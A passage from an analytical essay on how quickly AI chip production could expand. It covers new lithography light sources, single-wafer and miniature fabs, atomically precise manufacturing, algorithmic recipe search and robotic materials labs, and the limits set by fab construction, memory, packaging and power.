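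xLight aims to have a prototype ready to connect to a production environment by 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* confirms $150 million for building it in Albany, New York, and Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the company was raising another $350 million. Since xLight doesn't plan to make scanners, it needs ASML to accept its light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* cites a JPMorgan note according to which ASML sees no reason to switch.

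Sending the light to many scanners also requires mirrors that can withstand high power without absorbing too much of the light, and the accelerator has to run as reliably as the rest of the fab. If one laser supplies 20 scanners and has no backup, a breakdown stops all 20. Tom's Hardware expects free-electron lasers to take a decade or more to rival current light sources in production.

Other newcomers are working on alternatives to tin-droplet light sources or copies of them, but a laboratory source is far from ready for production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the prototype produces 15 watts, a fortieth of the 600 watts in current scanners.

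Substrate, another American start-up, wants to print with X-rays, which have even shorter wavelengths. Its machine contains a compact accelerator. The company claims that it has printed 12-nanometre features and can print every layer in a single exposure (Howells, 2026, *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*). EUV sometimes needs several exposures for one layer, each with its own mask, etching and cleaning.

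Cutting the number of exposures would shorten fab time more than making each one faster. Suppose a chip needs 80 exposures and spends 20 weeks in the fab, or an average of 1.75 days per exposure, including the steps around it. Removing ten exposures would save two and a half weeks and require ten fewer masks.

Substrate says its machine will cost $50 million, about a tenth of the price of ASML's most advanced scanner. But 莊 points out in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一* that X-rays require new resists, masks and optics, and can damage transistors. Experts cited there expect at least five more years of work, and Howells thinks reaching volume production could take a decade or more. Substrate also plans to run its own fabs instead of selling machines, so it has to master the rest of chip manufacturing, and existing fabs couldn't use its machines to expand their output.

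### Moving wafers one at a time

A fab can also become faster by moving wafers one at a time instead of in the usual batches of about 25. If a batch goes through 1,000 steps on machines that handle one wafer at a time and take two minutes for each, every wafer spends 50 minutes at each machine, including 48 minutes waiting for the rest of its batch. The batch needs about 35 days in total, while a wafer travelling alone would need less than a day and a half. These times exclude queues behind other batches.

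Rapidus, a Japanese foundry with government backing, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step. It promises a standard turnaround of 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, compared with up to 120 days elsewhere, according to MForum.ru's *Rapidus ускоряет освоение 2-нм техпроцесса* (2026). The standard turnaround is about what a priority batch might take in the 20-week fab described earlier.

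Furnaces and cleaning baths can treat many wafers at once, so a fab that uses single-wafer processing instead needs more machines for the same output, and its transport system has to make many more trips. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans while eyeing factories on*, describes the service as an express lane for customers who pay extra, and considers it an open question whether it can work economically at high volumes.

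Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 roughly a year later. If one customer had the entire initial output, Rapidus would finish orders of up to about 25,000 wafers sooner than the older 20-week fab, which produces 5,000 wafers a week. For an order of 60,000, the older fab would finish about 18 weeks earlier. At 25,000 wafers a month, Rapidus could be faster for orders of any size if its yield was as good.

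Rapidus's main problem is now yield. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that the company had made functioning transistors but was having trouble combining them into working cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. The trouble put its plan for mass production in 2027 at risk. Foundries use SRAM to test a new process because it packs transistors very densely and a failed cell shows where to look for the fault.

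Fast turnaround should help here, since engineers could test up to 24 corrections a year if each took 15 days. But they still have to work out what caused each failure, and more rounds don't guarantee that they will.

### Very small fabs

Minimal Fab, a system developed at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, uses wafers 12.5 millimetres across and machines about 30 centimetres wide. Sealed capsules carry one wafer at a time between the machines, so the building doesn't need a large cleanroom. An optical writer draws the circuit patterns without masks.

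This suits sensors and other simple chips that customers need in small numbers. But the chip features are around half a micrometre wide, a size that leading chipmakers used in the early 1990s. A large AI processor also wouldn't fit on the wafer, since its die can be more than twice as wide as the wafer itself.

Atomic Semi, an American start-up, also wants to build small, fast fabs. Its founders are Sam Zeloof, who had made simple chips in his parents' garage, and the chip designer Jim Keller. The company makes its own machines so that it can change them quickly. It has published little about its yields or how fine its patterns are, and both would have to be far better than those of garage-made chips before it could produce an AI processor.

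A fab like this could save a start-up with a simple design months on each prototype. Engineers could also use it to test new materials or devices. AI chips would benefit only if those results held on the machines and at the dimensions used in a leading fab.

### Building products atom by atom

Atomically precise manufacturing would replace every step after design. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules and bond them to a product at chosen positions. Assemblers could also build copies of themselves. Chips made this way would not need masks or repeated deposition and etching.

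Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) works out the engineering for machines that are made of stiff, diamond-like materials and work in a vacuum. Molecular mills would make small parts, and larger machines would join them into bigger blocks until the product reached a useful size. One example is a one-kilogram desktop system that would make about a kilogram of products an hour.

The speed comes from using many small devices. If an arm's tip moves at the same speed at any arm length, an arm ten million times shorter can repeat a movement ten million times as often. *Nanosystems* assumes about a million operations a second for each device. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them all within an hour, one atom per operation, would take about 14 quadrillion devices. Reaching that number from a single device would take 54 doublings, which is why the proposal depends on machines that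 can make more machines.

Drexler also suggested shortening the wait for products through "design ahead", in which engineers would use known physics to design and simulate products before the tools to make them existed. Chip companies do something similar on a smaller scale when they start a design with an early version of a foundry's process design kit. But the further the tools are from existing, the more the design depends on predictions about them, and engineers can't find its mistakes by testing a sample until the tools exist.

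The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers couldn't work. He raised two problems:

- "Fat fingers". Controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and the manipulators, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit.
- "Sticky fingers". An atom would often bond to the manipulator and refuse to let go.

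Drexler replied that his proposal did not use such fingers. A device would hold a molecule by one end and press its reactive end against the right spot, and choosing the right molecules would make the wanted bond form. He pointed to ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins, as evidence that molecular machines can build things.

In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things. He asked what would guide the reactions without water. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would guide them, without a solvent. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure that they react as intended.

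Smalley's objections are strong against a universal assembler that can put any atom anywhere, but weaker against a machine that uses a small set of well-chosen reactions, which is closer to what *Nanosystems* describes. Ribosomes show that machines can build complicated products from molecules in a programmed order, but not that other machines could build diamond or a processor. That depends on whether particular reactions work reliably, which Drexler and Smalley couldn't settle by argument.

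The US National Academies reached a similar view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress requested. The committee found that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency they would eventually reach, or the best route to them. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

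Some later experiments, and a few earlier ones, have gone in this direction. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place by mechanical contact alone. This shows that a tip can place an atom, although placing one silicon atom on a silicon surface is far easier than building a machine.

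The most useful technique today starts with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen atoms. The tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope removes selected hydrogen atoms. A gas containing phosphorus then reacts with the exposed silicon, and a new layer of silicon buries the phosphorus. In 2012, a team led by researchers at the University of New South Wales used this method to make a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. The transistor worked at temperatures close to absolute zero. Researchers have since used the method to make small quantum devices, which can be useful with only a few precisely placed atoms.

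An AI processor needs far too many atoms to be made this way. The top layer of an 8-square-centimetre die has about 5 × 10¹⁵ silicon atoms. If the pattern required removing hydrogen from one in a hundred of them, a tip that removed 1,000 atoms a second would take about 1,700 years to pattern one layer. Finishing in a day would take more than 600,000 tips working in parallel. So far, the technique also places only a few kinds of atom on a few surfaces, and it can't make copies of the microscope it uses.

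### How good a new process has to be

These tools all have to compete with processes that foundries have spent years improving. Suppose a new fab takes seven weeks to process a wafer instead of 20, and matches the old fab's output of 5,000 wafers a week. The old fab's yield is 49%. On an order that would take the old fab 60,000 wafers, the new fab delivers sooner if its yield is above 24%. On an order of 600,000 wafers, it needs a yield of at least 44%, because the time spent processing replacement wafers grows with the size of the order. At a yield of 10%, the larger order would take the new fab more than 11 years.

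Prototypes can tolerate a much lower yield. If a wafer holds 70 dies, two wafers at 10% yield provide about 14 working chips, 13 weeks sooner than the old fab would. This makes prototypes the natural first market for a fast new process, but the customer then has to decide where to make the product in volume. Moving to another foundry requires a new layout that follows its design rules, as well as new masks and another round of samples, which could easily take more time than the fast prototypes saved.

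## Automated search for new manufacturing processes and materials

A foundry with a new machine still has to find settings that work for that machine and for every other step of the new process. The complete set of settings for one step, such as gas flows, pressure, power and temperature, is called a recipe. Engineers find recipes largely by trial and error. Software can help them choose what to try next, as it does in the search for circuit designs, but in a fab they have to process and measure a real wafer to score each recipe.

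### How foundries develop a process node

Nearly half of the specialised steps in chipmaking use plasma, an electrically charged gas that removes or deposits material, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). For one such step, engineers typically test about a hundred recipes out of possibly many trillions, and each test costs more than $1,000.

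Measurement is usually the slowest part of a test. In the conference talk *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (2024), Richard Gottscho, an adviser to the chief executive of the etching and deposition machine maker Lam Research, broke down the test cycle. His times add up to between 14 hours and six days, of which electron microscopy takes 12 to 120 hours.

*Reliability Analysis of Semiconductor Material Processing for Advanced Integrated Circuit Chip Manufacturing* explains that a deviation that looks acceptable at one step can cause damage after later steps. If a film is slightly too thick, for example, the next etch may stop before it reaches the wire underneath. Besides tuning each step separately, engineers therefore need to send test wafers through the whole process. In the 20-week fab described earlier, this takes about seven weeks if the wafers get priority. Engineers look for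 failed memory cells and broken wires, trace each fault to a step, change that step and send more wafers. The yield rises as they remove the causes one by one.

TSMC began volume production of its 5nm node in 2020, 3nm at the end of 2022 and 2nm in late 2025, so recent nodes have come two and a half to three years apart. Each node takes longer than that to develop, but teams work on several at once. Intel's 18A took 34 months to go from the early design kit to the first product. IBM showed a 2nm test chip in May 2021, and Rapidus, which builds on IBM's technology, is aiming for mass production in 2027. Those six years include setting up a new company and its fab, so they are a poor guide to how long an established foundry would take.

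### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Most automated searches for recipes use Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where every test is expensive. It works like this:

1. Engineers decide which settings the program may change and how to score a result, for instance by its distance from the target shape.
2. They run a few starting recipes on wafers.
3. The program fits a statistical model to the results. For any untested recipe, the model predicts a score and estimates how far off that prediction could be. The uncertainty is small near recipes that the engineers have tested and large far from them.
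4. The program picks the recipe with the best combination of prediction and uncertainty.
5. The engineers run that recipe, add the result to the data and return to step 3, until a recipe meets the target or the money runs out.

One common rule for step 4 is:

rating = predicted distance from target − k × uncertainty

The program tries the recipe with the lowest rating. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while recipe B has 14 and 6. With k at 0.5, their ratings are 9.5 and 11, so the program tries A. With k at 1, the ratings are 9 and 8, so it tries B, which looks worse but might turn out much better. If B then gives a distance of 20, the model also raises its predictions for recipes similar to B, and the program moves on to different ones.

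### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam tested this method against the company's own engineers. Both used a simulator, because experiments on real wafers would have been expensive and noisy. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by adjusting 11 settings until six measurements were all within range. About one in 35,000 random recipes would have succeeded. Each recipe cost a simulated $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

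Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three novices played. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. Three versions of Bayesian optimisation then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer.

| Player | Cost to target |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone, in one attempt allowed to run to the end | $739,000 |
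| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

The engineers made quick progress at first but then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. In the best combination, the expert did the early work, narrowed the range of each setting and then handed over to an algorithm. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. When the expert handed over at the earliest point, the best algorithm had too little information and beat the expert in only 42% of attempts. Gottscho reports that it beat the expert in 99% of attempts when the handover came at the best point. Handing over later raised the cost again, because the expert's last experiments cost more than they saved.

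Kanarik and colleagues found the best point for engineers to hand over to the algorithms only after trying several, and they say that using the method on real processes would require finding that point in advance. They also expect engineers to resist the method. The engineers changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms changed many at once and gave no reasons.

Gottscho promises savings of both cost and time in his slides, but the game measured only cost. The engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, so $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If the expert handed over to the algorithm after spending $20,000, the expert would need four batches and the algorithm 16, for a total of 20 instead of 21. If every batch takes equally long, halving the cost therefore saves almost no time. An algorithm that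 proposes several recipes per batch could save more time.

### Results on real wafers

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) applied such an algorithm to production wafers. It searched for better ways to do dicing, the step that cuts a finished wafer into dies, using three laser passes with 11 settings in total. The algorithm proposed three recipes at a time, a technician ran them, and a microscope showed whether the edges had chipped or cracked. The team added strength tests only after the search had narrowed, because these tests break at least ten dies for every recipe.

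The search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the new process wasn't ready any sooner.

| Recipe | Wafers cut per hour |
|---|---|
| Engineer, starting from a standard recipe | 3.01 |
| Best recipe tested during the search | 2.81 |
| Recipe calculated from the final model | 3.25 |
| The same recipe after an engineer refined it | 4.03 |

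The 34% gain that Leeftink and colleagues report in their introduction is the one in the last row, and achieving it took an engineer. The algorithm searched first and the engineer finished the work, the reverse of the order that won Lam's game. The search still freed the engineer for other work during those three weeks. The faster recipe saves about two hours per batch of 25 wafers.

Dicing is also an easy case, because the result is visible soon after the cut and no later layer depends on it. Even so, the model could be wrong. When the team used it to calculate a recipe that put speed first, the recipe cracked 16% of the corners, too many for production.

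*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) claims to find an etching recipe in five rounds. The method trains one neural network to imitate the etching machine and a second to work backwards from the desired result to the settings, then adjusts the second using feedback from the machine. On a real reactor, five rounds at half a day each would take two and a half days. That excludes the experiments needed to collect training data for the first network, and a truly new process has no such data yet.

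Language models can now operate laboratory machines too. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes an agent connected to an atomic layer deposition machine, which builds up films roughly one layer of atoms at a time. A researcher can ask for a film of a certain thickness, and the model issues commands from a short list that the machine's software accepts. Language models have some of the prior knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. But they may answer the same request differently each time, and Yanguas-Gil warns that in a chip fab, contamination or low yield can spread through many steps before anyone notices.

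### Simulated fabs

If a simulator can stand in for the wafer, an algorithm can afford millions of mistakes. Gottscho compares what it costs to try a recipe in three ways:

| | Set-up | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reactor | over $1 million | $1,000 | half a day |
| Physics simulator | $100,000 of programming | 11 cents | 8 minutes |
| Neural network trained on the simulator | $30,000 of simulations | far below a cent | about a millisecond |

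Running a hundred recipes one after another would take 50 days on the reactor and 13 hours on the simulator. The difficulty is making the simulator accurate. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted theirs until it reproduced laboratory results qualitatively, but its measurements still varied by about 2 nanometres from run to run. That variation was acceptable for a hole 200 nanometres wide, but it would be a large error on the smallest features of a leading chip. Gottscho calls the simulated process a "cousin" of the real one and argues that engineers can learn a lot from it without trusting its exact predictions.

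Neural networks that predict etching directly have the same weakness. *EPreNet* describes one such network and cites an earlier one whose predictions of how far etched patterns deviate from their masks had an average error below 15%.

Making a simulator more accurate requires measurements from real wafers. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) fits a simulator of deep silicon etching to measured cross-sections, using 20 real samples for one of its two recipes. That is a small number for one recipe, but a process node has hundreds of steps, and accuracy on one recipe may not carry over to another, so the total could be large.

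Chip companies are also making simulations faster. In *Semiconductor Industry Accelerates Design Manufacturing With NVIDIA Blackwell and CUDA-X*, Costa reports that Synopsys's programs for simulating transistors, atoms and lithography run 12, 15 and 20 times as fast on Nvidia's processors as on "comparable CPU infrastructure". The article is a vendor's announcement, and in it Jeff Wu of TSMC, a customer, predicts that the technology "will expedite process development". Faster simulation helps most at the start, when a foundry compares transistor shapes that it hasn't built yet. In the late stages, an eight-minute simulation is already 90 times as fast as the laboratory test, and cutting it to 24 seconds doesn't make the test result arrive sooner.

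### Predicted materials and robotic laboratories

New nodes sometimes need new materials, such as better insulators or metals for thinner wires. Computers can search for these by calculating the energy of a hypothetical crystal and comparing it with the energy of every known or predicted mixture of the same elements. If no mixture has lower energy, the crystal counts as stable.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence that the crystals were at once new, credible and useful. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to hundreds of predicted crystals that other laboratories had made independently.

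The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make such compounds. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays, and software then interprets the X-ray pattern and plans the next attempt. The researchers reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The calculations assume that every element has its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two elements share places at random. About two-thirds of the A-Lab's compounds were more likely to be known, disordered materials of this kind, and most of the rest had appeared in earlier literature.

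In their January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team write that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". They now count 36 successes among 57 targets, with four more results inconclusive, and use "new" to mean new to the prediction software. They still count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats the original count of 41.

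Di Gianluca and colleagues then tested 34 predictions from public databases against a stricter standard. Only three were previously unknown compounds that formed a predicted ordered structure. A fourth formed a new structure that differed from the prediction, and ten came out disordered. Elsewhere, one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a chemical family that chemists understand well, while another made none of the 15 sulphides and selenides it attempted. In 2025 Microsoft's generative model MatterGen proposed a compound whose disordered form chemists had first made in 1971.

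Some of these failures are easy to avoid, because a newer model can estimate from the formula alone whether a compound will be disordered. Robotic laboratories are also useful for systematic work where novelty doesn't matter. *The Precursor Genome* reports 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab ran, covering every possible pair of 46 ingredients. Data on what does and doesn't react could improve later predictions.

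### From a new compound to a production chip

No chipmaker has publicly reported using a material from GNoME or the A-Lab in production. The experiments so far don't test most of what a chip material must do. The A-Lab makes powders, and Di Gianluca and colleagues melted their samples with an electric arc and baked the best of them at 1,000 °C for a week. A fab has to deposit an even film a few nanometres thick, and has to stay below roughly 400 °C once the first wiring is in place. The material must also survive later etching and cleaning without contaminating the machines.

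A resist for EUV lithography has to meet many demands at once. According to *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, chemists have to choose its viscosity, how fast its solvent evaporates and how far acid spreads through it with the production process already in mind. A resist that prints well in the laboratory is useless if small process drifts in the fab ruin it.

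Some robotic laboratories make thin films and whole devices. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one that can make and measure an estimated 216 experimental solar cells in a working day. These cells need only a few layers, which the robot deposits from solution. By contrast, a transistor on a leading node can't be tested properly until it has gone through much of the fabrication process, and some defects appear only after billions of switching cycles.

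Qualification takes years even for a known compound. Intel announced in late 2003 that it had working transistors with a new insulator, later revealed to be based on hafnium, and shipped the first processors containing it in late 2007. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) expresses the hope that generative models and robots together will cut materials discovery from years to days, but four years of work like Intel's would still follow.

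### Choosing experiments or running them

The time a foundry spends on successive rounds of test wafers is roughly:

development time = number of rounds × (choosing + running + measuring)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a node needs 12 rounds, and each round takes one week to choose the changes, seven weeks to run wafers through the fab with priority, and two weeks to measure them and trace the faults.

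| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 weeks |
| Choosing takes no time | 108 weeks |
| Wafers spend half as long in the fab | 78 weeks |
| Better choices halve the number of rounds | 60 weeks |

Choosing experiments well could matter a great deal, even though running and measuring them takes up nine-tenths of the time. An AI that chose well enough to halve the number of experiments needed would save 60 weeks, which is more than a fab twice as fast would save. An AI that only made planning instant would save 12 weeks.

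The evidence for such a large improvement is thin. Lam's combination halved the cost of one step in a simulation, and the dicing search on real wafers took as long as an engineer would. Nobody has published a comparable test on a complete process, where many rounds happen because a fault shows up only on a finished wafer. For now, carrying out experiments looks like the tighter limit. For single steps, the most promising target is measurement. Gottscho claims that measuring profiles during the process, instead of cutting up wafers to examine under a microscope, could make the cycle 100 times shorter.

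Finishing a process node a year sooner would bring AI chips forward by up to a year, but only if they were designed for that node and their designs were ready in time.

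## Adding factories, packaging, memory and data centres

A company with a finished design and a working process node still can't get many AI systems if the factories are full. In August 2026 SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), broke ground on a plant in Indiana. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said there that he expected the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

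An AI system needs processors, packaging, memory and power at the same time, so the scarcest of them limits how many systems go into service. Suppose the industry can make processor dies for 100,000 packages a week, but can package only 90,000, supply memory for 80,000 and find powered data-centre space for 95,000. Only 80,000 would go into service each week. Doubling the number of processor wafers would not raise that total, and making 25% more memory would raise it by only 12.5%, because packaging would then become the limit.

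### How long a new fab takes

Ning and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a new foundry takes three to four years to build before production can begin. Other sources give shorter times. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. That average leaves out permits and preparation. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, includes both in its estimates, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

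| | VerWey, construction to production | Exyte, permits and design included |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | not given |
| South Korea | 20 months | not given |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey adds the Middle East) | 23 months | 34 months |
| China | 23 months | not given |
| Americas (Exyte: US only) | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 26 months | 23 months |

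The two columns probably measure different things. TechSpot says Exyte's figures run to the start of wafer production, but that would make Taiwan's 19 months, which include permits, shorter than VerWey's 21 months, which do not. Exyte may stop counting when the building is ready for its machines. The United States is slow in both sets of figures, and VerWey found that it had become slower. American fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

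TSMC's recent fabs are a better test of the three-to-four-year estimate. The production dates below come from the company's 2026 earnings calls, and the starting dates from its earlier announcements.

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | April 2022 | late 2024 | just over 2½ years |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | August 2022 | end of 2025 | just over 3 years |
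| Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | end of 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Arizona, second fab | by December 2022 | planned for third quarter of 2027 | over 4½ years |

The estimate is too long for Kumamoto, which makes older kinds of chip, and too short for the second Arizona fab. Kaohsiung isn't a good test of building speed, because TSMC switched the planned fab to 2nm after construction began and that node wasn't ready until late 2025. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, and that there were "no shortcuts".

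Counting from the announcement can make a fab look much faster to build than it is. In April 2026 TSMC said that it was adding a 3nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. By Wei's figures, TSMC can't have started building the fab from bare ground that month.

### Why American fabs take longer

Permits explain less than half of Exyte's 19-month gap between the United States and Taiwan, though people often blame them. American construction starts in month 14 instead of month 6, which accounts for 8 months. The other 11 come from construction itself, which takes 24 months instead of 13. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and they need less detailed drawings because they have built so many fabs. TechSpot gives experience as the main reason for Taiwan's speed.

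Exyte estimates that building a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 35 million hours, 10,000 people working 40 hours a week would need about 20 months. Doubling the workforce wouldn't necessarily halve that time, because there may not be enough qualified pipefitters and electricians, and only a limited number can work in the same room at once.

Once the building is finished, the machines have to be installed and connected. A typical leading fab has about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and so on, or 100,000 connections in total. TSMC had finished constructing the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but volume production will start about a year and a half later, a wait that faster construction would not have shortened.

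Foundries can add some capacity sooner by using the fabs they already have. TSMC is converting 5nm machines to 3nm work and plans to close two old fabs and reuse the space. Wei also said that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's fabs by 1 or 2%, which would add 50 to 100 wafers a week in the earlier example of a 5,000-wafer fab.

### Lithography machines

A new leading-edge fab also needs EUV scanners from ASML, which recorded sales of 44 in 2024. Current scanners expose 220 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, a scanner that runs 75% of the time can support about 1,400 wafers a week. The 5,000-wafer-a-week fab therefore needs four scanners, and ASML's 2024 sales would equip 11 such fabs.

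ASML can't expand quickly, because its suppliers have to expand too. The German company Zeiss, for example, is the only maker of the mirrors. In November 2022 ASML planned to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, which allowed three to four years for the expansion. Orders were weak during that time, so ASML and its suppliers had less reason to hurry. Delivery is also a large job. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, carried on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to ASML (cited in VerWey).

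A customer can pay or persuade ASML to deliver sooner, but as long as ASML's output is fixed, another customer has to wait longer. Priority batches in a fab delay other batches in the same way.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity because the patterns are much coarser and the machines are easier to get. TSMC earned about 8% of its revenue from advanced packaging in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, when total revenue reached $122 billion. Its advanced packaging revenue therefore grew about 70% in one year, compared with 36% for the whole company, although higher prices may explain part of that growth.

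In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was adding a lot of capacity every year for CoWoS, its main packaging technology for AI chips, but still couldn't meet demand, according to NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). Packages are also getting larger. If the next generation takes up twice the area, a packaging line finishes half as many, so TSMC needs twice as many lines to ship the same number.

A new packaging plant takes about as long as constructing a fab in Asia. SK Hynix planned to start building a $13 billion packaging and test plant for HBM in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027, about 20 months later. Plants in new places can take longer to start. The company announced its Indiana plant in April 2024 and broke ground more than two years later.

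### High-bandwidth memory

HBM production is harder to expand because it also needs memory wafers. In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). New plants from Samsung in South Korea and Micron in Japan won't start production until 2028. TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026) reports that Chey prefers to expand in South Korea because the infrastructure is already there.

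SK Hynix plans to double its wafer capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year (James, 2026, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*). TSMC expects its revenue from AI processors to grow by 55% or more a year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it by about nine. Revenue isn't the same as chip output, and each memory wafer will hold more data over time, but the gap between the two growth rates is very large.

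For now, memory makers are filling part of the gap by moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. This gets AI companies their memory sooner but leaves less for other buyers. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. The research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4%, mainly because of memory and storage prices.

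SK Hynix has a commercial interest in predicting a long memory shortage, because customers worried about supply sign long-term contracts. By October 2026, such contracts covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

### Racks, buildings and power

Rack assembly is the easiest of these steps to expand. It needs ordinary factory space, and Nvidia said in April 2025 that new plants run by its partners in Texas would start mass production in 12 to 15 months. New designs cause more trouble than a lack of space does. For example, makers of Nvidia's GB200 racks lost months around the start of 2025 to overheating and leaks in the cooling system.

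A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, and connecting it to the grid can take much longer. The utility may need new substations, power lines and power stations, each with its own permits and equipment orders. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that the biggest new sites could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

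Companies can avoid some of this wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but they still need fuel, turbines and permits. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI over turbines in Mississippi that power its Colossus 2 data centre.

### What xAI built in 122 days

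The first Colossus, in Memphis, is the best-known example of a data centre built quickly. xAI says it built the system, with 100,000 Nvidia processors, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled its size in another 92. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said such a project would normally take about four years, three of them for planning.

xAI didn't have to put up the building. It moved into an empty factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, and it brought in gas turbines because the grid connection was too small. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024, after xAI had announced that Colossus was running. So the 122 days cover fitting out a building, installing the processors and getting them to work together, but not a full grid connection.

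The 122 days also don't include making the chips. That is about 17 weeks, and at the durations used earlier a chip spends 20 weeks in the fab and six in packaging, so even a chip started on the first day would have arrived too late. xAI needed processors that were already finished or well into production. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send his other companies thousands of chips reserved for Tesla.

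Colossus shows that a company can cut the last step, preparing a data centre, from years to months if it has a suitable building, a lot of money and a place in the queue for chips. This puts chips into use sooner but doesn't increase the number produced.

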